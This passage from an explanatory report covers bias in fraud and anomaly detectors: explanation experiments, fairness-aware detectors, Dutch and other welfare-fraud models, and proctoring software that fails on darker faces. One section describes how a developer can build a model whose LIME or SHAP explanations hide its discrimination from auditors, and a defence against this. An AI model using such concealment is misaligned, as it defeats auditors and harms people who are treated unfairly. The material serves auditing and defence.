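An organisation without the data may try to guess the group from names, which can hide much of the inequality. Suppose the guess correctly identifies 90% of group B but also puts 3% of group A in group B. Because group A is much larger, only 38% of the people labelled B belong to it. If the wrong guesses are unrelated to foreign accounts, the measured flag rates are 4.7% for group B and 2.4% for group A. The detector then appears to flag group B about twice as often as group A, when the true figure is 3.5 times.

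It is better to ask a sample of customers for the information, or to let an outside body hold it and return only the totals. Keeping the protected data away from the people who build the detector also makes it less likely to end up among the inputs. But an organisation that refuses to hold any such data can't show that its detector treats groups equally.

### Do people notice an unfair clue?

Two experiments suggest that analysts who read explanations every day would often miss an unfair clue, so their reviews are probably not a substitute for these tests. Both experiments used prediction models and members of the public, so they apply only partly to analysts who review anomalies.

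Goyal and colleagues had 350 people in the United States judge whether loan applicants would repay on time. The applications came from real loans, to which the researchers had added an invented gender or university. They deliberately trained the models to favour men. In each set of ten applications, the model predicted that 60% of the men and 40% of the women would repay. Some participants saw the applicant's gender, and others saw the university, with women's colleges as the proxy. About 60% of participants also saw a chart of how much each feature had contributed to the prediction. The table gives the effect of adding that chart:

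| | Gender shown | University shown |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness rating of the model, out of 5 | −0.89 | +0.11 (not significant) |
| Women accepted | −13 percentage points | −7 percentage points |
| Men accepted | −4 points (not significant) | no change |

Explanations helped participants recognise the bias when the chart listed gender, but not when it listed the university. In both cases, participants who saw the chart accepted fewer women. Some adopted the model's bias against women's colleges and wrote that an applicant "didn't go to a good college". Explanations also raised measured accuracy, but this doesn't justify the decisions, because the researchers had built a link between gender and repayment into the data, so agreeing with the bias counted as correct.

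After ten applications, the researchers told participants that the model was biased, and told some of those who saw applicants' universities which ones had mostly female students. Participants who had the chart and were told both things then accepted 10 percentage points more women than before, but their decisions were no fairer than those of people who had received neither the chart nor a warning. The warning seems only to have undone the harm from the explanation. Even after hearing about the bias, one participant wrote that the AI "probably has a good reason to" discriminate.

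*Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2022) compared two models that gave identical answers. The 600 participants read 14 short biographies and decided whether each person was a professor or a teacher. One model used job-related words such as "faculty" and "kindergarten". The other used words that predict gender, such as pronouns, "dance" and "engineering". Each model made six mistakes, labeling three female professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors. A third of the participants saw the model's answers without highlighted words.

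Participants rated the model whose explanations highlighted job-related words 3.5 out of 5 for fairness and the one whose explanations highlighted gendered words 2.5, although both made the same errors about the same people. The highlighted words therefore changed people's opinion of a model but gave no information about how fair its results were. An auditor who judged the two models by their explanations would have approved the first and rejected the second.

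The explanations didn't make people more accurate either. Participants were right 59% of the time with no words highlighted, 57% with job-related words highlighted and 58% with gendered words highlighted, and the differences were not significant. *When Should Humans Override AI?*, Gallaga's summary from the University of Texas, reports that participants were 4.5 percentage points more likely to overrule the model when they saw gendered words, and that they overruled correct answers as well as wrong ones.

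Without explanations, participants mistook 41% of women professors for teachers, compared with 22% of men professors. When the explanations highlighted gendered words, this gap shrank from 19 percentage points to 10, because participants made fewer errors about women and more about men. The gap grew when the explanations highlighted job-related words instead.

When an explanation showed that a model used gender, people followed the bias more in the loan study but resisted it in the biography study. This may be because a pronoun is plainly irrelevant to someone's job, while the loan chart listed gender among financial features that looked reasonable. The results agree more on proxies, where people didn't recognise the bias if the explanation showed a plausible feature. A foreign account is a plausible feature in a fraud investigation.

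### Models designed to deceive the explanation

A dishonest organisation can also build a model that produces false explanations. LIME and SHAP rely on altered copies of a record, which often look different from any real record. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed that a developer can therefore build a model that discriminates against real people but gives harmless answers for the artificial copies. They tested models that decided purely on race or gender, using data about criminal defendants, American communities and German borrowers, and the explanations mostly listed harmless features instead. LIME was easier to fool than SHAP.

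Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, developed a defence that is itself an anomaly detector. It checks whether the model's answer for an item fits its answers for the most similar real items:

$$s = \frac{d_{\text{other}}}{d_{\text{other}} + d_{\text{same}}}$$

Here $d_{\text{same}}$ is the typical distance to nearby real records that got the same answer, and $d_{\text{other}}$ is the typical distance to those that got a different one. If $d_{\text{same}}$ is 4 and $d_{\text{other}}$ is 1, then $s$ = 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2, which is low and means the answer is out of place. If such answers are much more common for altered copies than for real records, the model probably masks some of the features it uses. The program then discards the suspicious copies and computes the explanation from the rest. In Carmichael and Scheirer's tests, this exposed the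 masked features.

The defence works only if the auditor has real records that the organisation did not select. Carmichael and Scheirer also describe defences that make the altered copies more realistic, so that a model can't easily recognise them. *SHLIME* (2025) is a newer attempt to foil Slack and colleagues' attack.

Comparing flag rates across nationalities is a simpler safeguard. A model built to hide discrimination must still discriminate against real people to serve its purpose, so the inequality remains visible in its results for real records. An auditor who suspects bad faith should therefore start with those results and not treat the explanations as independent evidence.

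### Repairing the detector

Deleting nationality is rarely enough to make a detector fair, though it does stop the detector from treating two otherwise identical customers differently. The ordinary detector that Shekhar and colleagues used for comparison had no access to the protected attribute and still flagged groups unequally. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that leaving out a sensitive attribute is neither necessary nor sufficient for fair results. In some real cases, including it has made disadvantaged groups better off.

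The bank could also delete the foreign-account feature. The detector might then flag every group at the same 2% rate, but the bank might miss frauds that only this feature would have revealed. A narrower feature may keep most of the benefit. If the bank worries about thieves moving money out of reach, it could record whether a customer added a foreign account in the last few days. A customer who has had one for ten years would then get no extra points.

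FairOD, the detector that Shekhar and colleagues designed, instead changes what an autoencoder learns. During training, it minimises the sum of three terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{copy}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{parity}} + \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{order}}$$

The first term is the usual reconstruction error. The second is the absolute value of the correlation between anomaly scores and group membership. The third grows when the order of scores within a group departs from that of an ordinary detector, especially near the top. Without it, the detector could equalise flag rates by flagging people at random. The weights $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ set how much each goal matters. FairOD needs the protected attribute for training but not for scoring new customers.

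Shekhar and colleagues tested FairOD on six datasets, two of them synthetic, in which one group was four times as large as the other. FairOD flagged the two groups at nearly equal rates. By the study's own fairness measure, it improved on the ordinary autoencoder ninefold on average. Detection accuracy stayed about the same, with slight gains on some datasets that they attribute to fewer false positives in the smaller group. The "anomalies" included abusive tweets and people who earn more than $50,000 a year, so the results are little help in estimating how many more frauds a bank would miss with FairOD.

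FairOD also tends to keep the ordinary detector's ranking within each group. If that detector ranks people with foreign accounts first, FairOD will tend to do the same, and honest people in group B who hold such accounts will still be flagged more often than their neighbours. Scores can also be uncorrelated with group membership overall and still differ between groups at the top of the range, where people are flagged. The bank therefore has to compare flag rates again after training.

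Separate thresholds are easier to apply. The bank could flag the 2.52% of each group with the highest scores, which would keep the total at 2,520 flags. Flags in group B would fall from 168 to 50, and the flag rate in group A would rise only from 2.4% to 2.52%, because the extra flags are spread over so many people. However, the bank would need to know each customer's nationality when it decides whom to flag, and it could treat two customers with identical records differently because of their nationality. Shekhar and colleagues reject this approach because such treatment is unlawful in several settings.

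They make the same objection to FairLOF, an earlier method introduced in *Fair Outlier Detection* (Deepak P and Abraham, 2020). FairLOF adapts a detector that compares each item with its nearest neighbours, and can handle several attributes at once, including nationality and religion. Deepak P and Abraham report much fairer results, with a loss of quality that is sometimes marginal.

Equal flag rates are also a questionable goal if fraud is more common in one group. Suppose 2% of group B and 1% of group A commit fraud, and a perfect detector ranks every fraudulent customer above every honest one. If the bank flags 1.5% of each group, it misses a quarter of the fraudulent customers in group B, while a third of its flags in group A are false. Shekhar and colleagues defend equal rates by arguing that people should not suffer for bad luck, such as being born into a particular group. That argument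 is most convincing when nobody has reliable evidence that the groups differ. Such evidence is often lacking because past investigations were unequal.

### When a correlated feature is a legitimate clue

Many useful features are correlated with nationality, so a bank that removed them all might have little left to detect fraud with. Honest customers would also suffer if a less accurate detector flagged more of them. But each such feature the bank keeps brings extra checks for members of group B, whether or not they have done anything wrong. EU law handles such conflicts over ethnic origin by allowing a neutral-looking criterion that puts one ethnic group at a particular disadvantage only if it serves a legitimate aim and is appropriate and necessary. The directive behind this test doesn't cover differences of treatment based on nationality as such.

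To decide whether the account is a legitimate clue, the bank first has to check whether it predicts fraud within each group. If account holders commit more fraud than other customers in both group A and group B, the account provides information beyond nationality. If the difference disappears within the groups, the account is only a stand-in for nationality. The bank also has to check whether a narrower feature would work as well.

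A legitimate clue can still have too much influence on the score, because an anomaly detector weights it by rarity. Suppose that, in both groups, 1.5% of account holders and 1% of other customers commit fraud. Having an account then multiplies the odds of fraud by about 1.5. On a logarithmic scale, that justifies adding 0.4 points (the natural logarithm of 1.5), but the detector adds about 2.7.

To measure such a difference, the bank would have to investigate customers at random, because past flags overrepresent account holders. It would need about 7,700 account holders and as many other customers to tell 1.5% from 1% reliably, by the sample-size formula given earlier. Few banks would do this for every feature. An easier precaution is to limit how many points any proxy can add until the bank has evidence to justify more.

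## Public systems that selected people by nationality or origin

The Dutch tax service considered citizenship when choosing which childcare benefit applications to check. Rotterdam considered people's command of Dutch when choosing which welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. Both used risk-scoring models trained on past cases, as welfare agencies usually do, so these were not anomaly detectors in the strict sense. But like the bank's analyst, the officials received a flag and had to decide what to do about it.

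### The Dutch childcare benefits model

About 583,000 Dutch households receive childcare benefit. From 2013, the tax service's benefits office used a "risk classification model" to pick applications for staff to check. *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a July 2020 report by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), describes how the model worked. The office trained it on examples of correct and incorrect applications, which produced a scorecard that gave each application points for a few dozen indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the nursery. The total determined a risk score between 0 and 1, and each month staff checked the 100 applications with the highest scores.

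One indicator was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. On the May 2018 scorecard, the scores for the two answers differed by nine points. People with both Dutch and another nationality counted as Dutch, and the model did not distinguish between foreign nationalities. The director of the benefits office told the regulator that not being Dutch raised the risk score but could not produce a high score on its own.

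The staff who checked the selected applications couldn't see which indicators had raised the score. They could hold back the payment and ask the parents for documents. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), they could also label an application as fraudulent.

People outside the tax service raised concerns first. DutchNews.nl (2019) reported that a childminding agency in Eindhoven noticed a tax official keeping records of parents with two nationalities. A nursery in Almere noticed that half its parents had lost the benefit, almost all of them from foreign backgrounds. When the regulator asked about this in 2017, the tax service replied that it held no data on Dutch applicants' second nationalities and did not use nationality to select people for extra checks. In April 2019 the director admitted that this answer was partly wrong and partly incomplete. The regulator's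 investigators visited the office that month, questioned staff and demanded documents. They eventually obtained eight scorecards, and those from before October 2018 listed the citizenship indicator.

The regulator found the indicator unlawful for two reasons. It was unnecessary, because the office could have checked whether applicants were entitled to the benefit with a narrower indicator that combined nationality with residence status. It was also discriminatory, because it treated people differently by nationality without objective justification.

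Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021) imposed fines totalling €2.75 million on the finance minister. The fines also covered two practices unrelated to the model. The benefits office had kept the second nationalities of Dutch citizens on file, and staff had searched its databases by nationality when they suspected organised fraud. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 Ghanaians, staff requested data on every benefit applicant with Ghanaian nationality, including 6,074 who had applied for childcare benefit. Between May 2018 and February 2019, staff ran 213 database searches in fraud cases and requested nationality in every one.

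The minister accepted the findings and said that this should never have happened. By then the office had already dropped the indicator, because citizenship no longer helped to predict incorrect applications when it retrained the model in 2018, not because anyone had judged the indicator unfair. The office stopped using it that October, and the government told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that it removed the indicator completely in April 2019.

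Amnesty International goes further than the regulator and calls the use of the model racial profiling. The government replied that taking citizenship into account did not make nationality a risk factor, and that the regulator had not found that officials ended anyone's benefits because of nationality. Amnesty answers that a yes-or-no question about Dutch citizenship still separates people by nationality, and that the unequal treatment had already happened when the model selected them. Amnesty has the better argument on both points. The minister had acknowledged in 2020 that non-citizens were more likely to have their applications checked by hand. Whether case handlers selected people by second nationality is still disputed. The government told the Tweede Kamer that handlers could see second nationalities on their screens, but it denies that they used them to select people.

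The model was only a small part of the childcare benefits scandal. The tax service wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, sometimes over a missing signature, and demanded immediate repayment of large sums. The cabinet resigned in January 2021, and the government promised each wrongly accused parent at least €30,000. If the model selected 100 applications a month from 2013 to 2019, it selected roughly 7,000, but 42,000 parents and caregivers had come forward as victims by June 2021. Harsh rules and the searches for organised fraud must therefore explain much of the damage.

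The tax service also kept a blacklist of 270,000 people to detect fraud, and the regulator fined it a separate €3.7 million for this in 2022. The regulator's chairman told the Associated Press (2022) that the tax service had often wrongly labelled people as fraudsters for more than six years. EDPB's *Tax Administration fined for fraud ‘black list’* (2022) lists breaches of the rules on accuracy, storage and security, among others.

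### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

Between 2017 and 2021, Rotterdam used its model to rank all welfare recipients by fraud risk and selected about 1,000 of the highest-scoring people for investigation each year. Some only had their papers checked, while others had home visits during which investigators reportedly looked through laundry and counted toothbrushes. The training labels covered honest mistakes as well as deliberate fraud.

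The city paused the model in 2021. According to the Rainforest Journalism Fund, external auditors had found that citizens could not tell whether the algorithm had flagged them and that some of its data risked producing biased results. The Rotterdam Court of Audit named fluency in Dutch as an example of such data.

Journalists from Lighthouse Reports and the magazine Wired then measured how much such inputs mattered. Lighthouse Reports had asked dozens of public agencies across Europe for their models. After nearly two years of requests and negotiations, Rotterdam handed over the source code, a list of the inputs and their importance, and the model itself, which was more than any other agency provided. The city refused to release the training data but accidentally disclosed it in the code of a web page that contained charts.

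The model had 315 inputs and combined 500 decision trees, each with up to nine questions, so a score could depend on as many as 4,500 questions. Nobody can read such a model like the tax service's scorecard, so the journalists tested it in two ways. First, they compared the scores of real groups in the training data, such as men and women. Then they made copies of the data that differed in a single characteristic, for example one where everyone was a man and one where everyone was a woman, and scored everyone again. They counted a person as "high-risk" if their score was in the top 10% of the training data, as the city did in its own tests.

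| | Real groups compared | Only this characteristic changed |
|---|---|---|
| Women's average score compared with men's | 0.01 higher | almost 0.02 higher |
| Share of parents who were high-risk | almost 1.7 times the overall share | 1.09 times (one child) |
| High-risk rate of people who had not passed the Dutch language requirement | almost twice that of people who had | more than 1.5 times |

Comparing average scores and changing one characteristic at a time gave different results. Parents were often rated high-risk, but mainly because of other things they shared, such as past relationships; having a child added little by itself. Other differences between men and women partly hid the effect of gender, so comparing average scores made the model look fairer than it was. When the journalists changed only gender, women were 1.25 times as likely as men to be rated high-risk.

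Language had a larger effect, but it was spread over about 20 inputs, including the language a person spoke and whether they had passed the Dutch requirement. When the journalists simultaneously changed the inputs that measured command of Dutch, people who struggled with Dutch were 2.2 times as likely to be rated high-risk as people who spoke it well. A feature attribution for one recipient would probably have divided this effect into many small contributions. The city's ranking of inputs put age first, with nearly three times the weight of the next input. An auditor who looked only at the top of that ranking could have missed language, so it is safer to add up the contributions of related features or change them together.

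Lighthouse Reports also tested combinations of characteristics. When it gave everyone in the data the characteristics of a migrant mother, more than 26% were rated high-risk, over five times as many as when it gave everyone those of a single Dutch man.

The journalists couldn't check whether the model made more mistakes about migrants than about other people, because the city did not release the labels showing who had broken the rules. Some of the altered records were also unrealistic, such as one for a person over 60 with a small child. The journalists repeated the tests on artificial data and mostly got similar results.

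The journalists concluded, in an article carried by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, that the model discriminated by ethnicity and gender. Language is an imperfect proxy for ethnicity, but the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights already considered selecting people as high-risk by language to be indirect discrimination by origin. The city accepted the overall findings and said its own tests had produced similar results. It agreed that the language inputs were an unacceptable proxy for migrant background, but noted that some residents born in the Netherlands also have poor literacy.

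The model was also weak at its main task. The city's own evaluation found it only 50% better than choosing people at random. About 21% of a random sample of recipients had broken some rule, so perhaps 32% of the people the model selected would have, and two in three investigations would have found nothing.

Its training data also included very few young people, who got the highest scores, even though age was its most important input. The data contained only 52 people under 27, when a representative sample of that size would have contained about 880. The city had not chosen people for past investigations at random either. Some of the people in the data had come to its attention through anonymous tips, and others through campaigns that targeted a group, such as all young men on welfare in one neighbourhood.

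The city's code included a script to check for this kind of inequality, but the city confirmed that nobody had used it. The script compared groups by gender, age, district and relationship status, but not by language or origin, so it might have revealed the effect on migrants only indirectly, through the districts where many of them live. Rotterdam said it changed the inputs four times before abandoning the model, and that it was working on a new one that would be easy to explain.

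### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to avoid these faults from the start. Lighthouse Reports, which analysed the result, says the city spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare-fraud algorithm. The model, Smart Check, scored new welfare applications and flagged those that officials should investigate. The city left out nationality, gender and age. It also chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model whose score is a sum of separate terms, so anyone with access can see exactly how much each feature contributed.

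This did not make the results equal. In tests on past cases, the first version wrongly flagged people with a migrant background more often than others. The city reduced the difference by giving some of the past cases more weight in training. But when officials tried the corrected model on new applications, it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than other nationals, and women more often than men. The city then dropped the model.

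Exact explanations of single scores could not have revealed either problem, because the fault was a difference in errors between groups. A fairness correction also needs to be tested on new cases. In the pilot, the city could adjust the model only on people it had already investigated, and new applicants may differ from them in ways the correction doesn't account for.

### Sweden, the United Kingdom and Denmark

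The Swedish Social Insurance Agency pays a benefit to parents who stay at home with a sick child, and it used a model to select which applications to investigate. In 2018 a state inspectorate concluded that the model did not treat applicants equally, but the agency rejected that analysis as flawed. In 2024 the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet and its partners reported that the model disproportionately selected women, people with a foreign background, low earners and people without a degree. The agency had refused to explain how the model worked, so the journalists relied on data about who was selected and what the investigations found. The agency maintained that its system complied with Swedish law.

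In the United Kingdom, the Department for Work and Pensions scores almost a million claims a year for advances on Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit. According to Computer Weekly, the campaign group Big Brother Watch obtained internal documents and says they show "consistent, statistically significant bias" in the model. The department's analyses of this model and several pilot tools found differences by age and nationality, among other characteristics. These figures are better evidence than an outsider's estimate because they come from the department, but they don't show which inputs caused the differences. The department says that a person always makes the final decision on a claim, but this doesn't answer the complaint that the model selects people unequally.

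Denmark uses nationality more openly. Its "Model Abroad" searches for people who have moved away but still draw benefits, and Fortune (2024) reports that it relies in particular on the recipient's nationality. Amnesty International argues that this directly violates the right to non-discrimination, and says that 90% of the cases opened because of the model turned out not to be fraud. That figure alone is weak evidence of discrimination, because the bank's payment detector had a similar precision simply because fraud was rare. Showing discrimination in the results would require comparing the share of wrongly opened cases across nationalities.

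Some agencies have never made such a comparison. France's family benefits agency, CNAF, told Lighthouse Reports that it had never checked its model for bias.

The Netherlands has been slow to act on its own cases. DutchNews.nl's *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024) quotes the data protection authority as saying that "very little has changed" since the parliamentary inquiry into the scandal. In November 2025 the social affairs ministry received *Nationaliteit in de Sociale Zekerheid* (2025), a review of how social security bodies use nationality data. In May 2026 a commission urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination, according to NL Times (2026). A month later Amnesty International (2026) published a legal assessment of government risk profiling, with examples from Denmark, France and the Netherlands, and concluded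 that many such systems had led to human rights violations.

### What it took to find the clue

No official in these cases is known to have discovered the clue by reading the explanation of a flag. The tax service's scorecard came closest to exposing it, since it described the whole model and listed citizenship on a separate line that anyone could have recognised in seconds. But the people who trained the model worked with these scorecards for years, and the indicator stayed in the model until it stopped being useful. Its use led to a finding only when a regulator examined it, with the power to demand documents and the view that nationality was not an acceptable ground for selecting people.

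Auditors became suspicious of the language variables from Rotterdam's list of inputs alone. The journalists needed the model itself, and data to run through it, to find out how much those variables mattered. In Amsterdam and Sweden, the evidence came from comparing results by group. That method works even if the agency keeps its model secret, as long as someone else has the data, as the inspectorate did in Sweden.

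None of these methods would have detected the Dutch searches by nationality, because officials typed them in by hand. An auditor who examined only the model would have found one unlawful indicator but missed the request for data on thousands of Ghanaians. That request was discovered through witnesses and the office's own records, so an audit of a scoring system should also cover the other ways people come under investigation.

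### Could officials have checked a flag without a reason?

An official at the Dutch benefits office could ask for contracts and payment records to check whether an application was correct, but had no way to check whether the model had a good reason to select it. A careful check of the records protects a family from a wrong final decision, but the family may still have to wait for its money while others with the same entitlement are paid at once.

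Experience would not have helped the officials much, because they reviewed only the selected applications, just as the bank's analysts reviewed only the cases in their queue. To notice that the model selected too many non-citizens, the officials would have needed to know the share of non-citizens among all applicants.

Showing officials the reason for a flag would have made some flags easier to clear. Foreign nationals are entitled to childcare benefit only if they live lawfully in the Netherlands. If the screen had shown that citizenship raised the score, the official could have checked the applicant's residence status, found it valid and disregarded those points. But because entitlement depends on residence status, citizenship also looks like a sensible indicator, so officials might not have objected to its use. In the loan experiment described earlier, participants who saw that a model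 used gender rated it as less fair but still accepted fewer women.

If investigators in Rotterdam had been given a reason such as "poor Dutch", they could have confirmed that the person spoke little Dutch, but that would not have helped them tell whether the person had broken a rule. An official could only have recognised that the clue was irrelevant and cleared the case if nothing else looked wrong.

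Dutch parents under investigation often got no answer when they asked which information was wrong or which document was missing. The tax service refused to explain its decisions, and the official handling the file did not know why the model had selected it.

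## Faces, voices and other biometric features as clues

Rotterdam's auditors noticed the language variables by reading a list of the model's inputs. That method doesn't work for faces and voices, because a detector receives a face as pixels and a voice as thousands of sound measurements a second, with no column named "skin tone" or "accent" that someone could object to or delete.

Three separate faults can make a system that works with faces or voices treat some people worse than others:

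| Fault | Example | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| The detector uses a bodily feature as a clue | It gives high scores to men with beards | Compare flag rates, or change only that feature |
| The detector uses a recording artefact as a clue | It responds to the background noise of one clinic | Remove the artefact and score the recording again |
| The sensor works worse for some people | The software can't find a dark face in a dim room | Compare its output with what a person sees in the video |

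The two problems also need different fixes. A better camera won't stop the detector from treating a man's beard as unusual, and a fairer anomaly score won't help the software detect a student's face.

### What a heat map of a face leaves out

A heat map shows which parts of a photograph raised the score, but not which property of those parts did so. If it highlights the cheeks and chin, the clue might be a beard, skin tone, make-up, a shadow or the shape of the jaw, which all occupy the same pixels. This ambiguity matters less for the zipper described earlier, because the damage and the misleading border were in different places.

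Heat maps also make features that cover a large area look unimportant. Suppose an autoencoder has learned mostly from pale faces, and its copy of a darker face is off by 0.1 at each of 10,000 skin pixels and by 1 at each of 50 earring pixels. The squared errors add up to 100 for the skin and 50 for the earring. But each earring pixel contributes 100 times as much as each skin pixel, so the earring stands out on the map and the skin looks almost blank. Adding up the errors by region would show that the skin contributes more, though the auditor still wouldn't know whether the cause was skin colour or lighting.

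Heat maps are better at separating the face from its surroundings. In *Foundations for Unfairness in Anomaly Detection*, Livanos and Davidson (2024) found that roughly 22% to 24% of an autoencoder's error on celebrity photographs fell outside a rectangle around the face. Hats and backgrounds can therefore affect whose face looks anomalous.

### Finding out which property matters

One way to identify the property is to change it and leave everything else alone. An image generator can produce the same face with and without a beard, and the auditor can compare the two scores. But the generator may also make the clean-shaven face look younger or alter the light, so someone has to check each pair of pictures. As with nationality, the auditor should test the change in both directions, by adding beards to some faces and removing them from others.

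Comparing groups of real pictures avoids the need for artificial ones, but someone has to sort the pictures, and bodily features often go together. If a detector flags men more often than women, it may be responding to beards, short hair or neckties. Comparing bearded men with clean-shaven men would help show whether it is responding to beards.

A third approach explains the score in terms of named concepts instead of pixels or sound waves. *Toward Interpretable Speech Deepfake Detection using Artifact-Specific Experts and Calibrated Detection Scores* (2026) describes a detector of artificial speech that combines several small models, called experts, each trained to detect one named kind of flaw. Each expert's output measures the evidence on a logarithmic scale, where 0 favours neither side. To test whether this would expose a wrong clue, the researchers added an expert that measured only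 the lengths of silences. For one speech generator that the other experts had detected poorly, the silence expert gave a value above 2, which counts as very strong evidence. Silence lengths are a poor guide to whether a voice is artificial, so such a high value suggests a problem with the data. However, the researchers already knew about the problem with silences, and this kind of explanation can only reveal a wrong clue if someone has thought to include it as a concept.

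### Exam software that loses sight of students

Exam-proctoring software watches students through their webcams and flags behaviour that might indicate cheating, such as leaving the camera's view. To do this, it has to find the student's face. If it can't, it may report that a student sitting in front of the camera has left.

Yoder-Himes and colleagues (2022), in *Racial, skin tone, and sex disparities in automated proctoring software*, examined one such program, Respondus Monitor, at the University of Louisville. They collected its reports on 357 students in four large science courses in autumn 2020 and sorted the students by skin tone from their photographs:

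| Average per student | Darker skin (41 students) | Medium skin (187) | Lighter skin (129) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the exam with a face detected | 78% | 87% | 92% |
| All flags | 6.07 | 1.91 | 1.19 |
| "Missing from frame" flags | 4.79 | 1.39 | 0.83 |
| Share of the exam spent flagged | 7.6% | 3.3% | 1.6% |

Students with darker skin got 4.88 more flags than those with lighter skin. About four fifths of the difference (3.96 flags) came from flags for being missing from the frame, the type that depends most directly on finding a face. Darker-skinned students were also significantly more likely to get a medium or high "priority score", which instructors use to decide whose video to review.

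Men and women got similar numbers of flags overall, but women with darker skin got 5.6 times as many as women with lighter skin. The differences among men were mostly not significant. There were only 24 women and 17 men with darker skin, so it is uncertain whether the software really treated these women worse than the men.

The researchers then watched the 298 videos still available to see whether behaviour could explain the flags. They found possible cheating in 12. The rate did not differ significantly by skin tone, race or sex, and none of the 12 students was Black. The software had given eight of the 12 a low priority, so its recall was about a third. It gave 18% of all students a medium or high priority. If that share also held for the 298 videos, only about 7% of the students it recommended for review showed signs of cheating.

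The researchers recorded whether students left the picture, but not how often, so a difference in behaviour could still explain some of the flags. Students with darker and medium skin were also somewhat more likely to have the light behind or beside them. But a program that needs better lighting for dark skin still works worse for people with dark skin. The study covers one version of one product. *Watching the watchers* (Burgess, Ginsberg and colleagues, 2022) also found that remote proctoring software flags certain skin tones more readily.

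The explanation "missing from frame" is faithful, because the software raised the flag when it stopped detecting the student's face, but it is wrong about the student, who was still in the frame. An instructor can see this in seconds by playing the clip, so the explanation is far easier to check than a risk score for a benefits file. Even so, students with darker skin have more of their exam videos watched, and some instructors let the program interrupt students during the exam whenever it can't find their faces.

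### Robin Pocornie's complaint

Robin Pocornie, a Black bioinformatics student at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, took her exams in 2020–21 with a different program, Proctorio. She said it repeatedly showed the messages "face not found" and "room too dark", and that she had to sit with a lamp shining in her face. When she complained, the university asked the supplier. According to Erasmus Magazine's *Anti cheating software could be racist says human rights institute* (2022), the supplier said an external investigation had found nothing wrong.

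Pocornie took the case to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. In December 2022 the Institute issued an interim ruling that she had presented enough facts to suggest discrimination. Privacy International's *Free University must prove anti-cheating software did not discriminate* reports that the university then had ten weeks to prove that the software had not discriminated. This shift in the burden of proof matters because students have no access to the program or to other students' records.

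The final ruling, in October 2023, found that the university had not discriminated by using the software. The university had analysed its login data and shown that Pocornie did not have more problems than other students. The Institute attributed her delays to causes such as a poor internet connection and her glasses. But it added that Proctorio or similar software might discriminate in other situations, according to Times Higher Education's *University's use of online proctor in exams 'not discriminatory'* (2023).

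The Institute did find racial discrimination in how the university handled her complaint, which had waited seven months, according to Ad Valvas' *‘VU didn’t discriminate with software, but they did with handling the complaint’*. It did not blame the university for relying on the supplier's assurances under the pressure of the pandemic. The university apologised, but its statement, VU Amsterdam's *Ruling Netherlands Institute for Human Rights* (2023), describes the fault only as a lack of care.

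The login data could show whether Pocornie had more trouble than her classmates, but one student's records can't show whether the software fails more often on dark faces. Even the comparison with her classmates is doubtful, because the lamp may have prevented errors. Testing the software on students with different skin tones in the same room, with and without a lamp, would have answered the question more directly.

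### Anomaly detectors trained on faces

In proctoring, the step that finds the face is the main suspected cause of unequal scores. Zhang and Davidson (*Towards Fair Deep Anomaly Detection*, 2020) studied a detector that scored men and women differently even though it received complete photographs of faces. They trained a deep one-class detector to flag "plain" faces, using 20,000 photographs of celebrities labelled "attractive", with four times as many women as men. These labels are matters of opinion, so the experiment is useful as a test of fairness, not as a model for a real application.

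The 4,000 test photographs contained equal numbers of men and women, and the same share of each had the label "plain". The detector nevertheless flagged 1,146 men and 854 women. The women's flag rate was 75% of the men's, which fails the four-fifths rule described earlier. When trained on equal numbers of men and women, the detector passed the rule on this dataset, but not on the others in the study.

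Zhang and Davidson's own detector adds a second neural network, which tries to guess a person's gender from the position of their photograph in feature space. The two networks train in turn. The second gets better at guessing, while the detector minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{centre}} - \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{guess}}$$

The first term is the average squared distance of normal faces from the centre, and the second is the guessing network's error. Because of the minus sign, worse guesses lower the detector's loss, so it learns to discard information about gender. The training therefore includes one of the tests used for nationality, which is to train a model to predict the group. A larger $\lambda$ makes the results fairer but usually reduces accuracy somewhat.

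The new detector flagged 1,020 men and 980 women, and the old detector had also flagged 70% of these faces. Accuracy on faces improved slightly, probably because "plain" was equally common among men and women in the test. Training took six times as long and required the gender of every person in the training set. Zhang and Davidson acknowledge that making a detector fairer by gender could make it less fair by race. They suggest treating each combination of gender and race as a separate group.

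An equal flag rate still doesn't explain why men's faces had looked unusual. Livanos and Davidson came closer to an answer by using more specific labels. They ran an autoencoder and a one-class detector on two collections totaling 63,233 photographs, with 111 labels such as "eyeglasses" and "gray hair". In over 70% of the results, people with and without the labelled feature had flag rates within 20% of each other.

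Some of the exceptions were large. On the celebrity photographs, the autoencoder flagged people with beards about 3.2 times as often as people without them. The one-class detector flagged them only 1.3 times as often on the same photographs, but it flagged people with grey hair 2.4 times as often as others. The autoencoder flagged people with grey hair at almost the same rate as everyone else. In the other collection, which also includes politicians and athletes, neither detector flagged people with beards much more often than people without them. Very few labels, mainly ones about body weight, led to unequal treatment in every combination of detector and collection. An auditor therefore can't assume that a detector is fair because a similar one passed the same test, or because it was fair on other photographs.

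Rarity explains less of this than it did for nationality. Only 2.3% of the celebrities were bald, compared with 17% who had beards, yet the autoencoder's flag rates for bald people and others differed by only 16%. Across all labels, unequal flagging was most strongly associated with how hard a group's photographs were to compress, then with the share of the error outside the face, then with how unreliable the label was, and least with the size of the group. These correlations suggest where to look but don't prove a cause. To find out whether the beard itself raised the score, the auditor would still have to change only the beard.

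### What a recording reveals besides the voice

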